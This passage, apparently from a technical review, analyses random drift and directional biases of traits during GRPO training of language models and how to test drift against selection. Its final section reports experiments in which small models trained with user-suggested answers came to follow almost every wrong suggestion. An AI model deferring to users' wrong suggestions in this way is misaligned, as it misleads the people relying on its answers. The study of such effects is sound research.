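Momentum, the averaging in m, has little effect on the total spread. At the usual setting, m averages over roughly the last ten gradients. For pure noise, this cuts the typical step to 0.23η, but successive steps share most of their gradients and so tend to point the same way. Over many steps the two effects cancel, and the weight moves by about η√T, as it would without momentum. In the one layer that Wilam measured, weights moved 0.51 to 0.67 times this distance over 1,000 steps. Over 20,000 to 30,000 steps, the ratio fell from 0.65 early in training to 0.30 late, so successive movements partly cancelled.

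There is little direct evidence about momentum in reinforcement learning. In *Do We Need Adam?*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026) measured the cosine similarity between the accumulated momentum and the next gradient at step 50 of a GRPO run. It was −0.007, compared with 0.997 in supervised fine-tuning. They attribute the low value to the policy changing its own training data. However, independent sampling noise across hundreds of millions of weights would also give a value near zero, so the result is equally consistent with updates that are mostly noise.

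Adam also limits how far one unlucky batch can move a weight. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, prove that a single step can move a weight by at most 10 times the learning rate with the default settings, and about 1.4 times with settings common in language model training. They also found that about 99% of weights look unchanged after a step when rounded to BF16, the 16-bit format in which the model generates its rollouts. The optimiser usually keeps a more precise copy, so small changes still accumulate. Rounding delays noise more than it delays updates in a consistent direction. At a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, a weight of 0.01 needs about 13 steps in one direction to reach the next rounded value, while a random walk with steps of that size would need about 170.

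### Why η is not the configured learning rate

To get the η of the one-logit formula from the learning rate configured for the weights, divide that rate by √v for each weight, as Adam does, and add up the contributions of all the weights:

effective η = Σⱼ (η / √vⱼ) uⱼ²

Here uⱼ is the sensitivity of the trait's logit to weight j, and vⱼ is Adam's running average for that weight. A trait that depends strongly on many weights has a larger effective η than one that depends weakly on a few, even in the same run.

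The correction for √v alone can exceed a factor of a million. Mukherjee and colleagues set a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, but the gradients were so small that η/√v was mostly between 1 and 10. Plain gradient descent needed a learning rate of 0.1 to match Adam. Using 10⁻⁶ in the one-logit formula would therefore give a useless estimate of almost no drift.

The same experiments suggest that much of Adam's change to the weights is unnecessary for the task. With Qwen3-8B and long outputs, average accuracy over six benchmarks was 69.5% with Adam and 70.0% with plain gradient descent. Adam changed about 9% of the weights by more than 10⁻⁵, while plain gradient descent changed about 0.01%. These percentages depend on the cut-off, and *The Path Not Taken* (2025) warns that a fixed cut-off is unreliable for BF16 weights because the gap between neighbouring values grows with the size of the weight. The accuracy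 scores don't show whether Adam's extra changes make neutral traits drift further.

### Low-rank adapters

Many developers save memory by training a low-rank adapter, often called LoRA. They freeze each large weight matrix, train two thin matrices, and add their product to the frozen matrix. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, an adapter of rank 16 has about 131,000 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million, which is 128 times fewer. If each trainable number drifts at the same rate, the total distance in trainable parameters falls by a factor of about 11, the square root of 128.

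Training an adapter involves far fewer parameters than training the full model, but this doesn't necessarily reduce a trait's spread. The spread depends on how much of the trait's gradient lies in directions that the adapter can reach. A trait that the adapter can't affect stops drifting, but one that it can affect is still exposed to noise. Noise from other tokens may even affect that trait more, because the same habits now share fewer parameters. Developers also tend to use higher learning rates for adapters, which under Adam makes the steps of the random walk proportionally larger.

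An adapter may prevent some of the weight changes GRPO usually makes. Hoy and colleagues found that GRPO's full updates had a stable rank of 60 to 103. Stable rank is a rough count of the directions over which a matrix's change is spread, so a rank-16 adapter can't reproduce such an update exactly. The part it leaves out could be noise, useful learning or both.

### Policy churn in game-playing agents

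Before reinforcement learning on language models became common, researchers had seen shared weights and noisy updates change behaviour rapidly. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, studied agents that learn to play Atari games by estimating the value of every action and choosing the highest. After one update, the preferred action changed in about 9% of game states for one type of agent and 6% for another. When they asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates a 10% change would take, the median guess was 1,000.

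Much of this churn did not improve performance. In the game Pong, the preferred action still changed in about 5% of states per update after the score had stopped improving. Schaul and colleagues tested possible causes by removing them one at a time. Churn stayed high when they held the training data fixed or gave the network stable targets to learn from, but fell sharply when they replaced the deep network's learning with a linear model. They attribute the churn to noisy updates in a network where every update can affect every state. The same combination lets "wait" move with other tokens.

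The rates don't carry over to language models. An agent that always picks the highest-valued action can switch actions when two nearly equal values change slightly, whereas a language model's sampling probabilities change smoothly. Schaul and colleagues expected less churn in agents that learn a policy directly, though one preliminary result suggested it could be high there too. Hoy and colleagues measured a related quantity in language models, off-task change, but over whole training stages. Training on Countdown with GRPO shifted the chemistry outputs by a median of only 0.012 nats. Average off-task change under GRPO was 0.23 times the change on the trained task, compared with 0.53 for evolution strategies, though results varied widely between seeds.

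### Estimating η and N from checkpoints

The effective η and N depend on the trait, so it is most practical to fit them to saved checkpoints. These should be at least 50 steps apart so that momentum averages out.

1. Choose a trait that training clearly rewards, and calculate its g from logged rollouts by comparing rollouts for the same prompt. Measure how much its logit changes over D steps, and divide by D p(1 − p) g. The result is an estimate of η. Repeat this with two or three other rewarded traits. If the answers disagree widely, no single η describes the run.
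2. Measure the apparently neutral trait at 20 or more evenly spaced checkpoints. For a word, record the probability that each checkpoint gives it at fixed positions in fixed texts, which avoids sampling error. For a trait that needs whole rollouts, M samples add an error variance of about 1/(M p(1 − p)) per checkpoint. With 10,000 samples at a frequency of 50%, the error in the difference between two checkpoints is 0.028 logits, more than the 0.016 that the earlier example with N = 1,024 would drift in 100 steps.
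3. Take the differences between neighbouring checkpoints and calculate their variance around the mean difference. Subtract twice the error variance and divide by D. This gives V, the noise variance per step. Twenty differences determine V only to within about a third.
4. Calculate N as η² p(1 − p) / V. It will often be smaller than the number of rollouts, because V includes noise from other tokens. The predicted spread after T steps is √(TV), which needs neither η nor N.
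5. Repeat the third step with every second checkpoint, then every fourth. In a random walk, the variance of the differences doubles each time. Faster growth points to a push that persists for many steps, and slower growth to something that pulls the trait back.

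## What limits the walk and what gives it a direction

Without constraints, a neutral trait drifts further the longer training lasts. Most training recipes include something that slows or limits this drift. Some also include rules that push a trait steadily in one direction even though it earns no extra reward, and over thousands of steps a small steady push can move the trait further than noise does.

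### The KL penalty as a pull back to the start

The reference model in a KL penalty is usually the model at the start of the run. Suppose that each step pulls a trait's logit ℓ back by a fraction λ of its distance from the starting logit ℓ₀:

new ℓ = ℓ − λ(ℓ − ℓ₀) + noise

Let V be the variance of the noise in one step and S the variance of the logit across runs. Each step multiplies the distance by 1 − λ, and so the variance by (1 − λ)², and then adds V. The variance stops changing when

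S = (1 − λ)² S + V

For small λ, the solution is S = V / (2λ).

With λ = 0.001, the spread in the earlier example (a trait at 50% with η = 0.1) settles near 0.035 logits for N = 1,024 and 0.28 for N = 16. For N = 16, about two-thirds of runs are between 43% and 57% at any given time. Without the penalty, the spreads after 10,000 steps were 0.16 and 1.25 logits and still growing. The limiting spread equals the spread that a walk without the penalty reaches in 1/(2λ) steps, here 500. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) applies the same model, known as an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, to all the weights of a network near an optimum. For a single weight, its equation for the long-run covariance reduces to V / (2λ).

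The gradient of the penalty relates λ to β, the penalty coefficient that a developer sets. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) derives this gradient for a yes-or-no choice as p(1 − p)(ℓ − ℓ₀), which gives λ = ηβ p(1 − p). A λ of 0.001 in the example therefore needs a β of 0.04, near the top of the range the paper gives as typical, 0.001 to 0.05. At the bottom of that range, the cap would equal 20,000 steps of drift without the penalty, so it would barely limit a run of 10,000 steps.

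Substituting for V and λ gives

S = η / (2βN)

The factor p(1 − p) cancels, so rare and common traits have about the same long-run spread. But a rare trait takes longer to reach that spread, about 25 times as long at 1% as at 50%, because both its noise and its pull are weaker. At a frequency of one in a million, the pull per logit is 250,000 times weaker than at 50%, so the penalty does little to bring back a habit that training has almost eliminated. Che and colleagues saw this when they penalised wrong answers but not refusals. A 1.5-billion-parameter model stopped answering questions it could still solve, and they measured zero gradient from both the reward and the penalty at that point.

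The penalty also limits selection. A trait with selective advantage g settles about g/β logits from its start, where selection and the penalty balance. For g = 0.01 and β = 0.04, that is a shift of 0.25 logits, which moves a trait from 50% to 56%. Without the penalty, it would reach 87% after 10,000 steps. With N = 16, the random spread of 0.28 logits is larger than this shift, so a longer run no longer makes the selection easier to see.

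### Resetting the reference

Some developers periodically replace the reference model with the current policy. For a neutral trait, this resets ℓ₀ to the trait's current value, and the penalty then pulls the trait toward that value. The variance from each stage between resets adds to the variance from earlier stages. With a reset every 1,000 steps and λ = 0.001, the spread after 10,000 steps is about 0.10 logits for N = 1,024 and 0.82 for N = 16. Both are about two-thirds of what they would be with no penalty.

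Developers accept this because a fixed reference also holds back useful learning. NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes an eight-stage run on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, with resets when validation scores fell or stopped improving. NVIDIA found that the KL term could increasingly dominate the loss and shrink the policy's updates, even with a β of only 0.0001, and that resets restored progress. In the one-logit example, a β that small would take about 200,000 steps to cap the walk, so the simple formula may understate the pull in a real network.

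Resets also have theoretical support. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* that a penalty towards a fixed reference must be weak if the policy is to get close to the best possible reward. In their worst-case example, a penalty that weak lets the probability of the best response fall exponentially low while average reward rises. Resets allow a strong penalty at every stage, because the policy only has to improve a little before the next reset replaces the reference with the current policy.

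A developer could instead keep the original reference and weaken the penalty over time. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares this with resets and favours resets, which keep the policy near the good region found in the previous stage. The two methods allow similar amounts of neutral drift. Dividing β by i in stage i multiplies the long-run variance by i, and so do i stages with resets if each is long enough. However, only the weakened penalty still pulls the policy towards the original model.

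### Batch size, learning rate and averaging

Larger batches are the direct remedy, but halving the spread takes four times as much generation. With Adam, a larger batch alone doesn't shrink the random walk, so the developer must also lower the learning rate. The division of the batch matters too, because more prompts give a narrow trait more chances to appear, while more rollouts per prompt leave fewer groups without a signal. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) found that this division and the learning rate can each change which method of selecting prompts looks best, so it makes sense to tune them together.

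Lowering the learning rate steadily to zero over a run cuts the free random spread by 42%, but it also halves the total directed push. Doubling the number of steps restores the push but leaves the spread only 18% below that of the original run. Without a KL penalty, decay stops the trait from drifting further but doesn't reverse earlier drift. With a penalty, a slow decay lets the trait settle closer to the reference, because the long-run variance is proportional to the learning rate η.

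Averaging the weights of nearby checkpoints does little to reduce the spread of a free walk, because those checkpoints share nearly all their accumulated noise. Averaging over the last tenth of a run reduces the spread by about 3%. Averaging over the entire run reduces it by 42%, but includes early checkpoints that had learned little. With a KL penalty of λ = 0.001, the effect of past noise fades over about 1,000 steps, so averaging over 10,000 steps reduces the spread by more than half.

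### Groups in which every rollout scores the same

A unanimous group, in which all rollouts get the same reward, gives no trait a push. If each of G rollouts succeeds independently with probability s, the chance of such a group is

sᴳ + (1 − s)ᴳ

For groups of eight, the share that give no signal is 0.8% at a success rate of 50%, 66% at 95%, and 92% at 99%. Success rates of 5% and 1% give the same figures as 95% and 99%. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, applied the formula to solve rates for 215,608 mathematics problems and found that 44% of groups of eight would give no signal.

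The share of these groups often grows during training. In a GRPO run on mathematics problems reported in *EP-GRPO* (2026), it rose from 53.6% early in training to 61.8% late, and only the KL penalty acted on those groups. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) reports a peak of 85% in its experiments.

The noise fades more slowly than these shares suggest. GRPO rescales the advantages in every mixed group to a variance of 1, so a group with one success in eight adds as much noise as an even split. The noise variance is therefore proportional to the share of mixed groups. In the *EP-GRPO* run, the rise in unanimous groups would have reduced the typical random step by only about 9%. The noise fades earlier in Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, because lopsided groups get smaller advantages.

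Two common practices sustain the gradient noise. Adam's rescaling can offset the loss of signal until nearly every group is unanimous. Dynamic sampling discards unanimous groups and draws more prompts until the batch is full of mixed ones. Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026) point out in *ExTra* that this requires extra generation and discards the hardest problems. Dynamic sampling also keeps neutral traits moving at nearly the full rate late in training.

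### Ratio clipping

A rule that treats positive and negative advantages differently can give even a perfectly neutral trait a direction, and ratio clipping is one.

Developers often take several gradient steps on one batch to save computation. For each token, the algorithm tracks the ratio of its current probability to its probability when the policy generated the rollout. Clipping removes the push to raise the probability of a token with a positive advantage once this ratio exceeds an upper limit, such as 1.2, and the push to lower the probability of a token with a negative advantage once the ratio falls below a lower limit, such as 0.8.

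The upper limit mostly affects rare tokens. A token at 5% reaches it at 6%, but a token at 90% never does, since 1.2 times 90% is more than 100%. The upper limit therefore blocks some upward pushes on rare tokens, while the lower limit blocks some downward ones. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) measured the net effect of the two limits on entropy, which is high when a policy spreads its probability over many tokens, in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*. Training with random rewards and limits of 0.8 and 1.2 lowered entropy, so the upper limit had the stronger effect. A freshly initialised network, which gives all tokens similar probabilities, showed no such trend.

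Park and colleagues also tested the effect with a version of Adam and real rewards. They copied a three-billion-parameter model after its first update and gave each copy the same second update with different clipping limits switched on. The upper limit lowered entropy by about 0.0015 and the lower limit raised it by about 0.0006. These changes are tiny, but they can accumulate over a run. If "wait" is usually an unlikely choice where it appears, clipping would tend to make it rarer.

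The bias from clipping doesn't extend to every trait. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) reports experiments in which clipping had no systematic effect on probability forecasts, even with very tight limits. Researchers also dispute how much clipping explains some models' gains from random rewards.

### Group normalisation

Dividing by each group's standard deviation can't move a trait that is independent of reward, but it can favor a trait that has no effect on the average success rate. Suppose a habit raises success by one percentage point on problems solved 5% of the time and lowers it by one point on equally many problems solved half the time. The average success rate stays the same, but GRPO favors the habit because it gives more weight to differences on hard problems, where the standard deviation is smaller. The habit's g is about 0.013 with very large groups and 0.003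 with groups of eight. For a common habit with N = 1,024, even 0.003 is five times the g whose effect would match the noise over 10,000 steps.

Bereket and Leskovec found a stronger case when they trained models to forecast the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, with a reward that is highest on average for an honest forecast. On simulated data, standard GRPO pushed the forecasts to the most extreme values available, with an average calibration error of 0.239. When GRPO did not divide by the standard deviation of the rewards, the error was 0.002. Removing the division also reduced the error of a four-billion-parameter model on real gene experiments from 0.292 to 0.036. Once a policy favours high forecasts, its rewards vary more when the outcome is "no". Dividing by that larger standard deviation shrinks the penalty for overconfidence, which raises the forecasts further.

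Another distortion affects rare traits. If a trait appears in only one rollout of a group and the others all score the same, the size of its reward doesn't affect its advantage. A lone success in a group of 16 gets an advantage of 3.9 however narrowly it succeeded. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) warns that a lucky guess gets the same large advantage. In Che and colleagues' setting, where few rollouts attempt an answer, this effect turns a penalty of 4.5 for a wrong answer into a penalty of 1. The model then learns to answer once it is 50% likely to be right, instead of the intended 82%.

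Rewards that depend on the rest of the group can also shift where training settles. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) calculates that, with a bonus for diverse answers, normalisation moves the policy's resting point by up to 0.19 in probability. Nine-billion-parameter models came within 0.01 of the calculated values. Dropping unanimous groups adds a separate bias, which normalisation rescales but doesn't remove, according to *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026).

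### Stale rollouts

Rollouts become stale when the policy changes after they are generated. They can also be slightly off from the start, because the generation and training software compute slightly different probabilities. In *Ratio-Free Policy Optimization*, Xie, Boluki and colleagues (2026) measured the resulting error. Starting from a saved four-billion-parameter model, they took up to 31 updates on one batch and compared GRPO's gradient with one from fresh rollouts. After eight updates, the squared bias was at least 15 times the measurement noise. On a checkpoint from a GRPO run, it was 9 to 10 times the noise after 16 and 31 updates.

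In full training runs, raising the number of updates per batch from 1 to 32 lowered accuracy from 87.9% to 82.4% on mathematics problems and from 67% to 24% on coding problems. These results show that stale rollouts can harm training, but Xie and colleagues didn't measure the bias along any neutral trait. Such a bias could arise because a token pushed up in one update has a ratio above 1 in the next, which amplifies later pushes on that token.

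Repeated passes over a batch also increase the random part. Four passes over the same rollouts repeat the same sampling noise and can move a trait four times as far as one pass, while one pass over each of four fresh batches would typically move it only twice as far.

### Majority answers and self-reinforcement

Some training methods need no answer key. They reward each rollout for agreeing with the most common answer in its group, so whichever answer happens to lead gets reinforced. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, works this out for problems with two possible answers. If an answer has probability q and each group has three rollouts, the average push on its logit is proportional to

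F = q(1 − q)(2q − 1)

The push is zero at 50%, positive above and negative below, so noise picks a side and the reward then amplifies the choice.

Shared weights can make all the problems settle on the same answer. In Ding's model, each problem has its own weight and also depends on a shared one with strength c. More problems slow down learning in the individual weights but not in the shared weight, which collects a push from every problem. Beyond a critical number of problems, a small chance bias δ in the shared weight takes over:

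critical number ≈ ln(1/δ) / (c² ln(F* / F₀))

Here F₀ is the initial push and F* is the largest possible one. If problems start with logits of ±0.5, c is 0.3 and δ is 0.01, the critical number is about 100. A batch 100 times larger makes δ ten times smaller but raises the critical number only to about 150, so larger batches offer little protection against this kind of collapse. In Ding's tests on a small transformer, removing the shared direction prevented the collapse and restoring it brought it back, but the theory was poor at predicting which runs would fail.

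Plain gradient training tends to favour the more common of two equally correct answers, which is a weaker form of this feedback. In the equations of *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this tendency continues until one answer has all the probability. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) found that, in a toy run with three correct outputs, probability concentrated on the one the policy initially preferred.

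Language models lose variety in a similar way. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) trained a three-billion-parameter model on five kinds of problems with several correct solutions, using three training objectives with five seeds each. The variety of correct solutions fell in 14 of the 15 combinations of problem type and objective. On Python problems, the number the model solved in more than one way fell from 73 of 128 to as few as 22. Some of this may be ordinary selection, since one kind of solution can be easier to get right than another. When d'Aliberti and colleagues stored one example of each solution and trained on all of them equally, both variety and accuracy improved.

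### Movement towards low-noise regions

Noise may have a direction of its own when its strength varies from place to place. johnswentworth argued in *SGD's Bias* (2021), a post on the AI Alignment Forum, that training on random samples of data moves a network towards weights where the gradient varies less between samples. The analogy is a grain of pollen in unevenly heated water. Hot water knocks the grain about until it reaches a cooler region, where it moves slowly and stays longer. For a learning rate η and n samples per step, the post gives the extra push as

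−(η / 2n) ∇ · Var(gradient)

Steven Byrnes objected in the comments that uneven random motion doesn't always favor some positions over others. Air molecules move less freely inside a pile of rocks than in the open room, yet at equal temperature they are no denser among the rocks. He wondered whether the result depends on whether the noise level is set by where a step starts or where it ends. johnswentworth replied with the example of a walk that steps left or right with equal probability but leaves some positions less often, and so spends more time in them. He added that the average position need not move.

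Byrnes was right to ask where a step starts. In training, the current weights determine the noise in the next step, so the noise adds no push to the average step, but the walk still spends more time where its steps are small. For a neutral trait, that is near 0% and 100%. In a run of 10,000 steps with a large batch, most traits don't drift far enough for this to matter. The post offered no experiment, and its suggestion that the bias favours modular networks was a guess.

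### Networks that keep changing after the loss settles

Neuroscientists have observed that the brain's response to a familiar task can change over weeks while performance stays the same. *Learning continually with representational drift* (2025) defines this representational drift as change that neither reverts to an average nor affects performance. Artificial networks also drift, and in small ones researchers can mathematically separate the random part of the drift from the directed part.

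*Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network* (2023) continued to train a small model of the olfactory system after the model's performance had stopped changing. The noise from random samples was enough to keep the model's internal responses to odours changing. Many settings of the weights solved the task equally well, and the network moved among them in a pure random walk.

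Pashakhanloo (2025), in *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations*, asked which data drives the walk. He trained four types of small network, then continued training copies that differed only in the random data they received. When the weights moved in a direction that worsened performance, the learning rule pulled them back, as a KL penalty does, so they fluctuated around a centre. Nothing pulled them back when they moved along the set of equally good solutions, so they wandered freely. Inputs that the network had learned to ignore drove much of this drift. It was faster when those inputs had more variance or more dimensions. The drift rate was proportional to the cube of the learning rate, compared with the square in the one-logit formula. Pashakhanloo studied only the late phase of training. Earlier in training, noise can also push a network steadily along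 the set of solutions, often towards regions where small changes in the weights affect the loss less.

The total distance moved doesn't distinguish these cases. *Representational Drift and Learning-Induced Stabilization in the Olfactory Cortex* (2024) splits the measured change into steady movement towards a better solution, random movement that learning damps, and random movement that learning leaves alone. When a network starts far from the solution, the steady movement can dominate, making the measured "drift" larger with learning than without it. None of these networks were trained with reinforcement learning, so the results support the distinction between free and restrained directions but don't establish a rate of drift for a language model.

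### How each mechanism shows in training logs

| Mechanism | Effect on a neutral or apparently neutral trait | Sign in the logs |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | Limits | Differences between checkpoints stop growing as the gap between them widens |
| Reference reset | Loosens the limit | The KL value drops to zero, but the trait stays where it was |
| Larger batch | Limits, if the learning rate doesn't rise | Smaller changes between checkpoints; with Adam, only if the learning rate falls |
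| Learning-rate decay | Limits later movement | Changes shrink along with the learning rate |
| Checkpoint averaging | Limits slightly | The averaged model sits near the middle of the trait's recent path |
| Unanimous groups | Limit | A growing share of groups has zero reward variance |
| Ratio clipping | Directs, usually against rare tokens | Entropy falls even with random rewards, and less when the upper limit is off |
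| Group normalisation | Directs traits whose effect varies between groups | Equal average rewards with and without the trait, but unequal average advantages |
| Stale rollouts | Can direct; repeated passes add noise | Token ratios move away from 1, and results change with the number of updates per batch |
| Majority-answer reward | Directs after a chance start | Agreement rises while accuracy falls, and different problems get the same answer |
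| Uneven noise | Changes where the walk lingers | Long stays near 0% or 100%, with no average push on the logit |

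## Testing whether a change was drift or selection

A single run rarely shows whether a trait changed through drift or selection, so a developer has to repeat it with different seeds. Under selection, the trait moves in the same direction across runs instead of scattering as it does under drift. Before repeating the run, the developer fixes a way to score the trait and measures its selective advantage on the starting model. They then compare the average shift with the spread across runs and check how that spread grew over training.

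### Before training

Engineers should settle the definition of the trait, the grader, the test prompts and the step at which to measure before anyone looks at the trained model. An engineer who notices that the use of "wait" has doubled and then tests "wait" is ignoring the thousands of other phrases whose use could have doubled but didn't.

The next step is to estimate g from rollouts of the starting checkpoint, comparing only rollouts for the same prompt. With M rollouts, the standard error is about

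1 / √(M p(1 − p))

This measurement can detect strong selection, but it can't establish that a trait is neutral. For a trait at 50%, 10,000 rollouts give a standard error of 0.02, so an estimate of zero is still consistent with a true g of 0.04. In the earlier example (η = 0.1 and 10,000 steps), a g of 0.04 takes a trait from 50% to 97%. With 1,024 rollouts per step, a g of 0.0006 changes the trait as much as noise does over that run, and measuring a g that small would take about as many rollouts as the run itself, roughly ten million. The measurement also doesn't work for a trait at one in a million, because the trait would probably not appear in the sample.

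### Comparing the mean shift with the spread

Suppose a developer trains eight runs that differ only in seed, and the trait's final logits have a standard deviation of 0.16. If the trait is neutral, the average shift over the eight runs should be near zero, with a standard error of 0.16/√8, or 0.057. Because the developer estimated the spread from only eight runs, the 5% threshold is 2.36 standard errors instead of the usual 1.96. An average shift of more than about 0.13 logits in either direction is evidence of selection or some other directional effect. For a trait that starts at 50%, that is a move to 53% or 47%.

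| Seeds | Average shift needed at the 5% level, for a spread of 0.16 | Chance that every run of a neutral trait moves the same way |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.40 logits | 25% |
| 5 | 0.20 logits | 6% |
| 8 | 0.13 logits | 0.8% |
| 16 | 0.09 logits | 0.003% |

The last column gives a cruder test that uses only the direction of change in each run. It needs at least six seeds to reach the 5% level, but one extreme run can't distort it.

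A shift below the threshold doesn't show that the trait is neutral. With eight seeds, the test would detect a true average shift of 0.13 logits only about half the time, and one of about 0.19 four times in five. In the example with 1,024 rollouts per step, a shift of 0.19 corresponds to a g of roughly 0.0007.

### Run-to-run noise in a real model

Many studies compare a starting model with a single trained one and credit the whole difference to the training method. Chen, Le and colleagues checked how much of this difference comes from the random seed in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026). They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into thousands of features, and listed the 10,000 pairs of features most strongly active together in Qwen3-1.7B. They defined the distance between two models as the share of all listed pairs that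 appeared in only one model's list.

| Training method | Distance from the starting model | Distance between two seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.057 to 0.061 | 0.034 to 0.038 |
| GRPO and variants | 0.034 to 0.039 | 0.035 to 0.039 |

Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example outputs, moved the model much farther than the distance between runs with different seeds. The GRPO runs did not, although the model had improved at its task. Chen and colleagues treat the GRPO result as a failure to detect a change and warn that it can't rule out a change shared by all the runs.

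The distances hint at a shared direction. Two undirected walks from the same start should finish about 1.4 times as far from each other as from the start, because their variances add. The GRPO runs were about as far from each other as from the start, which would fit movement that is roughly half shared. This estimate is rough because the measure counts pairs that pass a cut-off, the runs ranged from 100 to 300 steps, and one run used a different reward.

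Chen and colleagues also prove a limit on tests of whether the starting model looks like just another run. With k runs, such a test can't give a p-value below 1/(k + 1), however large the effect. The limit is 20% with four runs, and reaching 5% takes 19. The test on the mean shift works with eight runs because it also assumes that a neutral trait is as likely to rise as to fall and that the shifts are roughly normally distributed.

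### How the spread grows

The earlier check used checkpoints from one run to see whether the variance of a trait's changes doubles when the interval doubles. The same check works across seeds. A constant selective push shifts the trait's average but barely changes how fast the variance grows. Faster growth can mean that the seeds settled on different solutions early and that training then reinforced the one each run had found.

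Eight final values are too few to check this, since they determine the variance only to within about 50%. The changes between checkpoints give a better estimate. Eight runs with 20 intervals of 500 steps give 160 changes, which are enough to estimate the variance to within about 12% after subtracting the average change in each interval.

*On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) gives further evidence that the weights as a whole follow a directed path. In experiments on eight models and seven algorithms, one dominant direction of the weight update accounted for more than 99% of the gain in reasoning and moved linearly during training. Extrapolating from an early stretch of training kept more than 96% of the performance. No one could forecast a random walk this way. The straightness alone would be weaker evidence, because a random walk in many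 dimensions also moves almost linearly along its main direction if that direction is picked after the run. Like the earlier straight-line fits, the result doesn't rule out drift in a neutral trait.

### The Price equation

The Price equation breaks a trait's change during training into parts. Let π(o) be the policy's probability of output o before an update and π′(o) its probability afterwards, on a fixed set of prompts. The reweighting of an output is

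ω(o) = π′(o) / π(o)

An output that becomes 4% more probable has an ω of 1.04. The average of ω over the old policy is always 1, because the new probabilities sum to 1.

Let s(o) be the output's trait score before the update and s(o) + Δs(o) its score afterwards. To get the new trait level, average the new score over the old policy's outputs, with each output weighted by ω. Subtracting the old trait level E[s] gives

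change in trait level = E[ω s] − E[s] + E[ω Δs]

where E is an average over the old policy. Since E[ω] is 1, the first two terms are the covariance of ω and s, so

change in trait level = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω Δs]

The first term is the change due to the policy producing different outputs. The second, the transmission term, is the change due to the same output getting a different score. If the trait is the use of a word such as "wait" and the scorer is fixed, the transmission term is zero, because an update can't change whether a given text contains the word. The transmission term matters for traits measured from the model's internal activity, because an update can change what the model computes when it reads the same text.

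Suppose an update raises "wait" from 25% to 26% of rollouts. Rollouts with the word have an average ω of 1.04, so E[ω s] is 0.25 × 1.04 = 0.26, and the covariance is 0.26 − 0.25 = 0.01. This equals the observed change, whether the word helped with the answers or just happened to appear in more of the right ones. The equation follows from the definition of ω, so it holds for any update. A close fit shows that the researchers measured the terms accurately, but not that selection took place, even though biologists usually call the covariance the selection term.

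To separate selection from luck, let ω̄ be the average of ω over all the batches that the policy could have drawn at that step. Then

Cov(ω, s) = Cov(ω̄, s) + Cov(ω − ω̄, s)

The first part is the expected change, which contains any selection. The second part comes from which batch was sampled and averages to zero, so for a neutral trait it is the drift. Huang and colleagues divide the change the same way in their equation for GRPO.

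A developer can estimate the expected part by branching, which means restarting several times from one checkpoint, with the optimiser's state restored and new prompts and rollouts each time, and averaging the changes. For a trait at 50% with a g of 0.01 and 1,024 rollouts per step, the noise in one step is about six times the push. The developer would need about 156 one-step branches for the average push to reach twice its standard error. Four branches of 39 steps reach the same ratio, but are too few to estimate the noise well.

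### The trait hitchhiking experiments

In November 2026, Soubki and colleagues tested the Price equation on three kinds of trait. In their toy policy they could compute each term exactly, so the equation was guaranteed to match the trait's path. They used this policy to see how many samples it takes to estimate the covariance. With at least 64 fresh samples per update, the estimated change over 2,000 updates was within about half a percentage point of the true change. With fewer samples, the error reached 2.4 points.

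Their second experiment trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on arithmetic questions with four options and an answer suggested by the user. They varied how often the suggestion was right and trained three seeds per condition for 100 updates, each with 16 new questions and eight rollouts per question. To measure how far the model followed suggestions, they asked it a fixed set of 512 questions twice, with a different wrong suggestion each time, and recorded how much more often it chose a wrong answer when the user had suggested it.

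| Suggestion right in training | Runs that ended up following almost every wrong suggestion |
|---|---|
| No suggestion | 0 of 3 |
| 10% | 0 of 3 |
| 25% | 0 of 3 |
| 50% | 1 of 3 |
| 75% | 2 of 3 |
| 90% | 2 of 3 |

In every condition, the change calculated from the Price equation and averaged over seeds ended within 0.016 of the measured change, on a scale where 1 means always following the suggestion. But the calculation needs the updated policy as an input, and Soubki and colleagues describe it as a way to account for past changes, not to forecast them.

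The differences between conditions are better evidence of selection than the fit. A model that can't yet do the arithmetic gets 25% by guessing, so copying a suggestion pays only if the suggestion is right more often than that. The habit took over in five of the nine runs where copying beat guessing and in none of the other nine. If all 18 runs were independent and the conditions made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 3% of the time. (They weren't fully independent, since runs with the same seed shared their arithmetic questions.)

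Runs in the same condition seem to have diverged by chance. The model learned the arithmetic almost perfectly when there were no suggestions, so a run that learned it early would have gained little from copying suggestions. Selection favoured two possible outcomes, and chance determined which one a run reached. The seed test would miss this selection, because two runs near 1 and one near 0 give a p-value of about 0.18.

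The third experiment was the 20-update run that tracked internal features of Qwen3.5-2B-Base on school mathematics problems. Besides the five features with almost no initial correlation with correctness, the run tracked ten with a clear initial correlation. For those ten, the predicted change per update correlated at 0.98 with the measured change.

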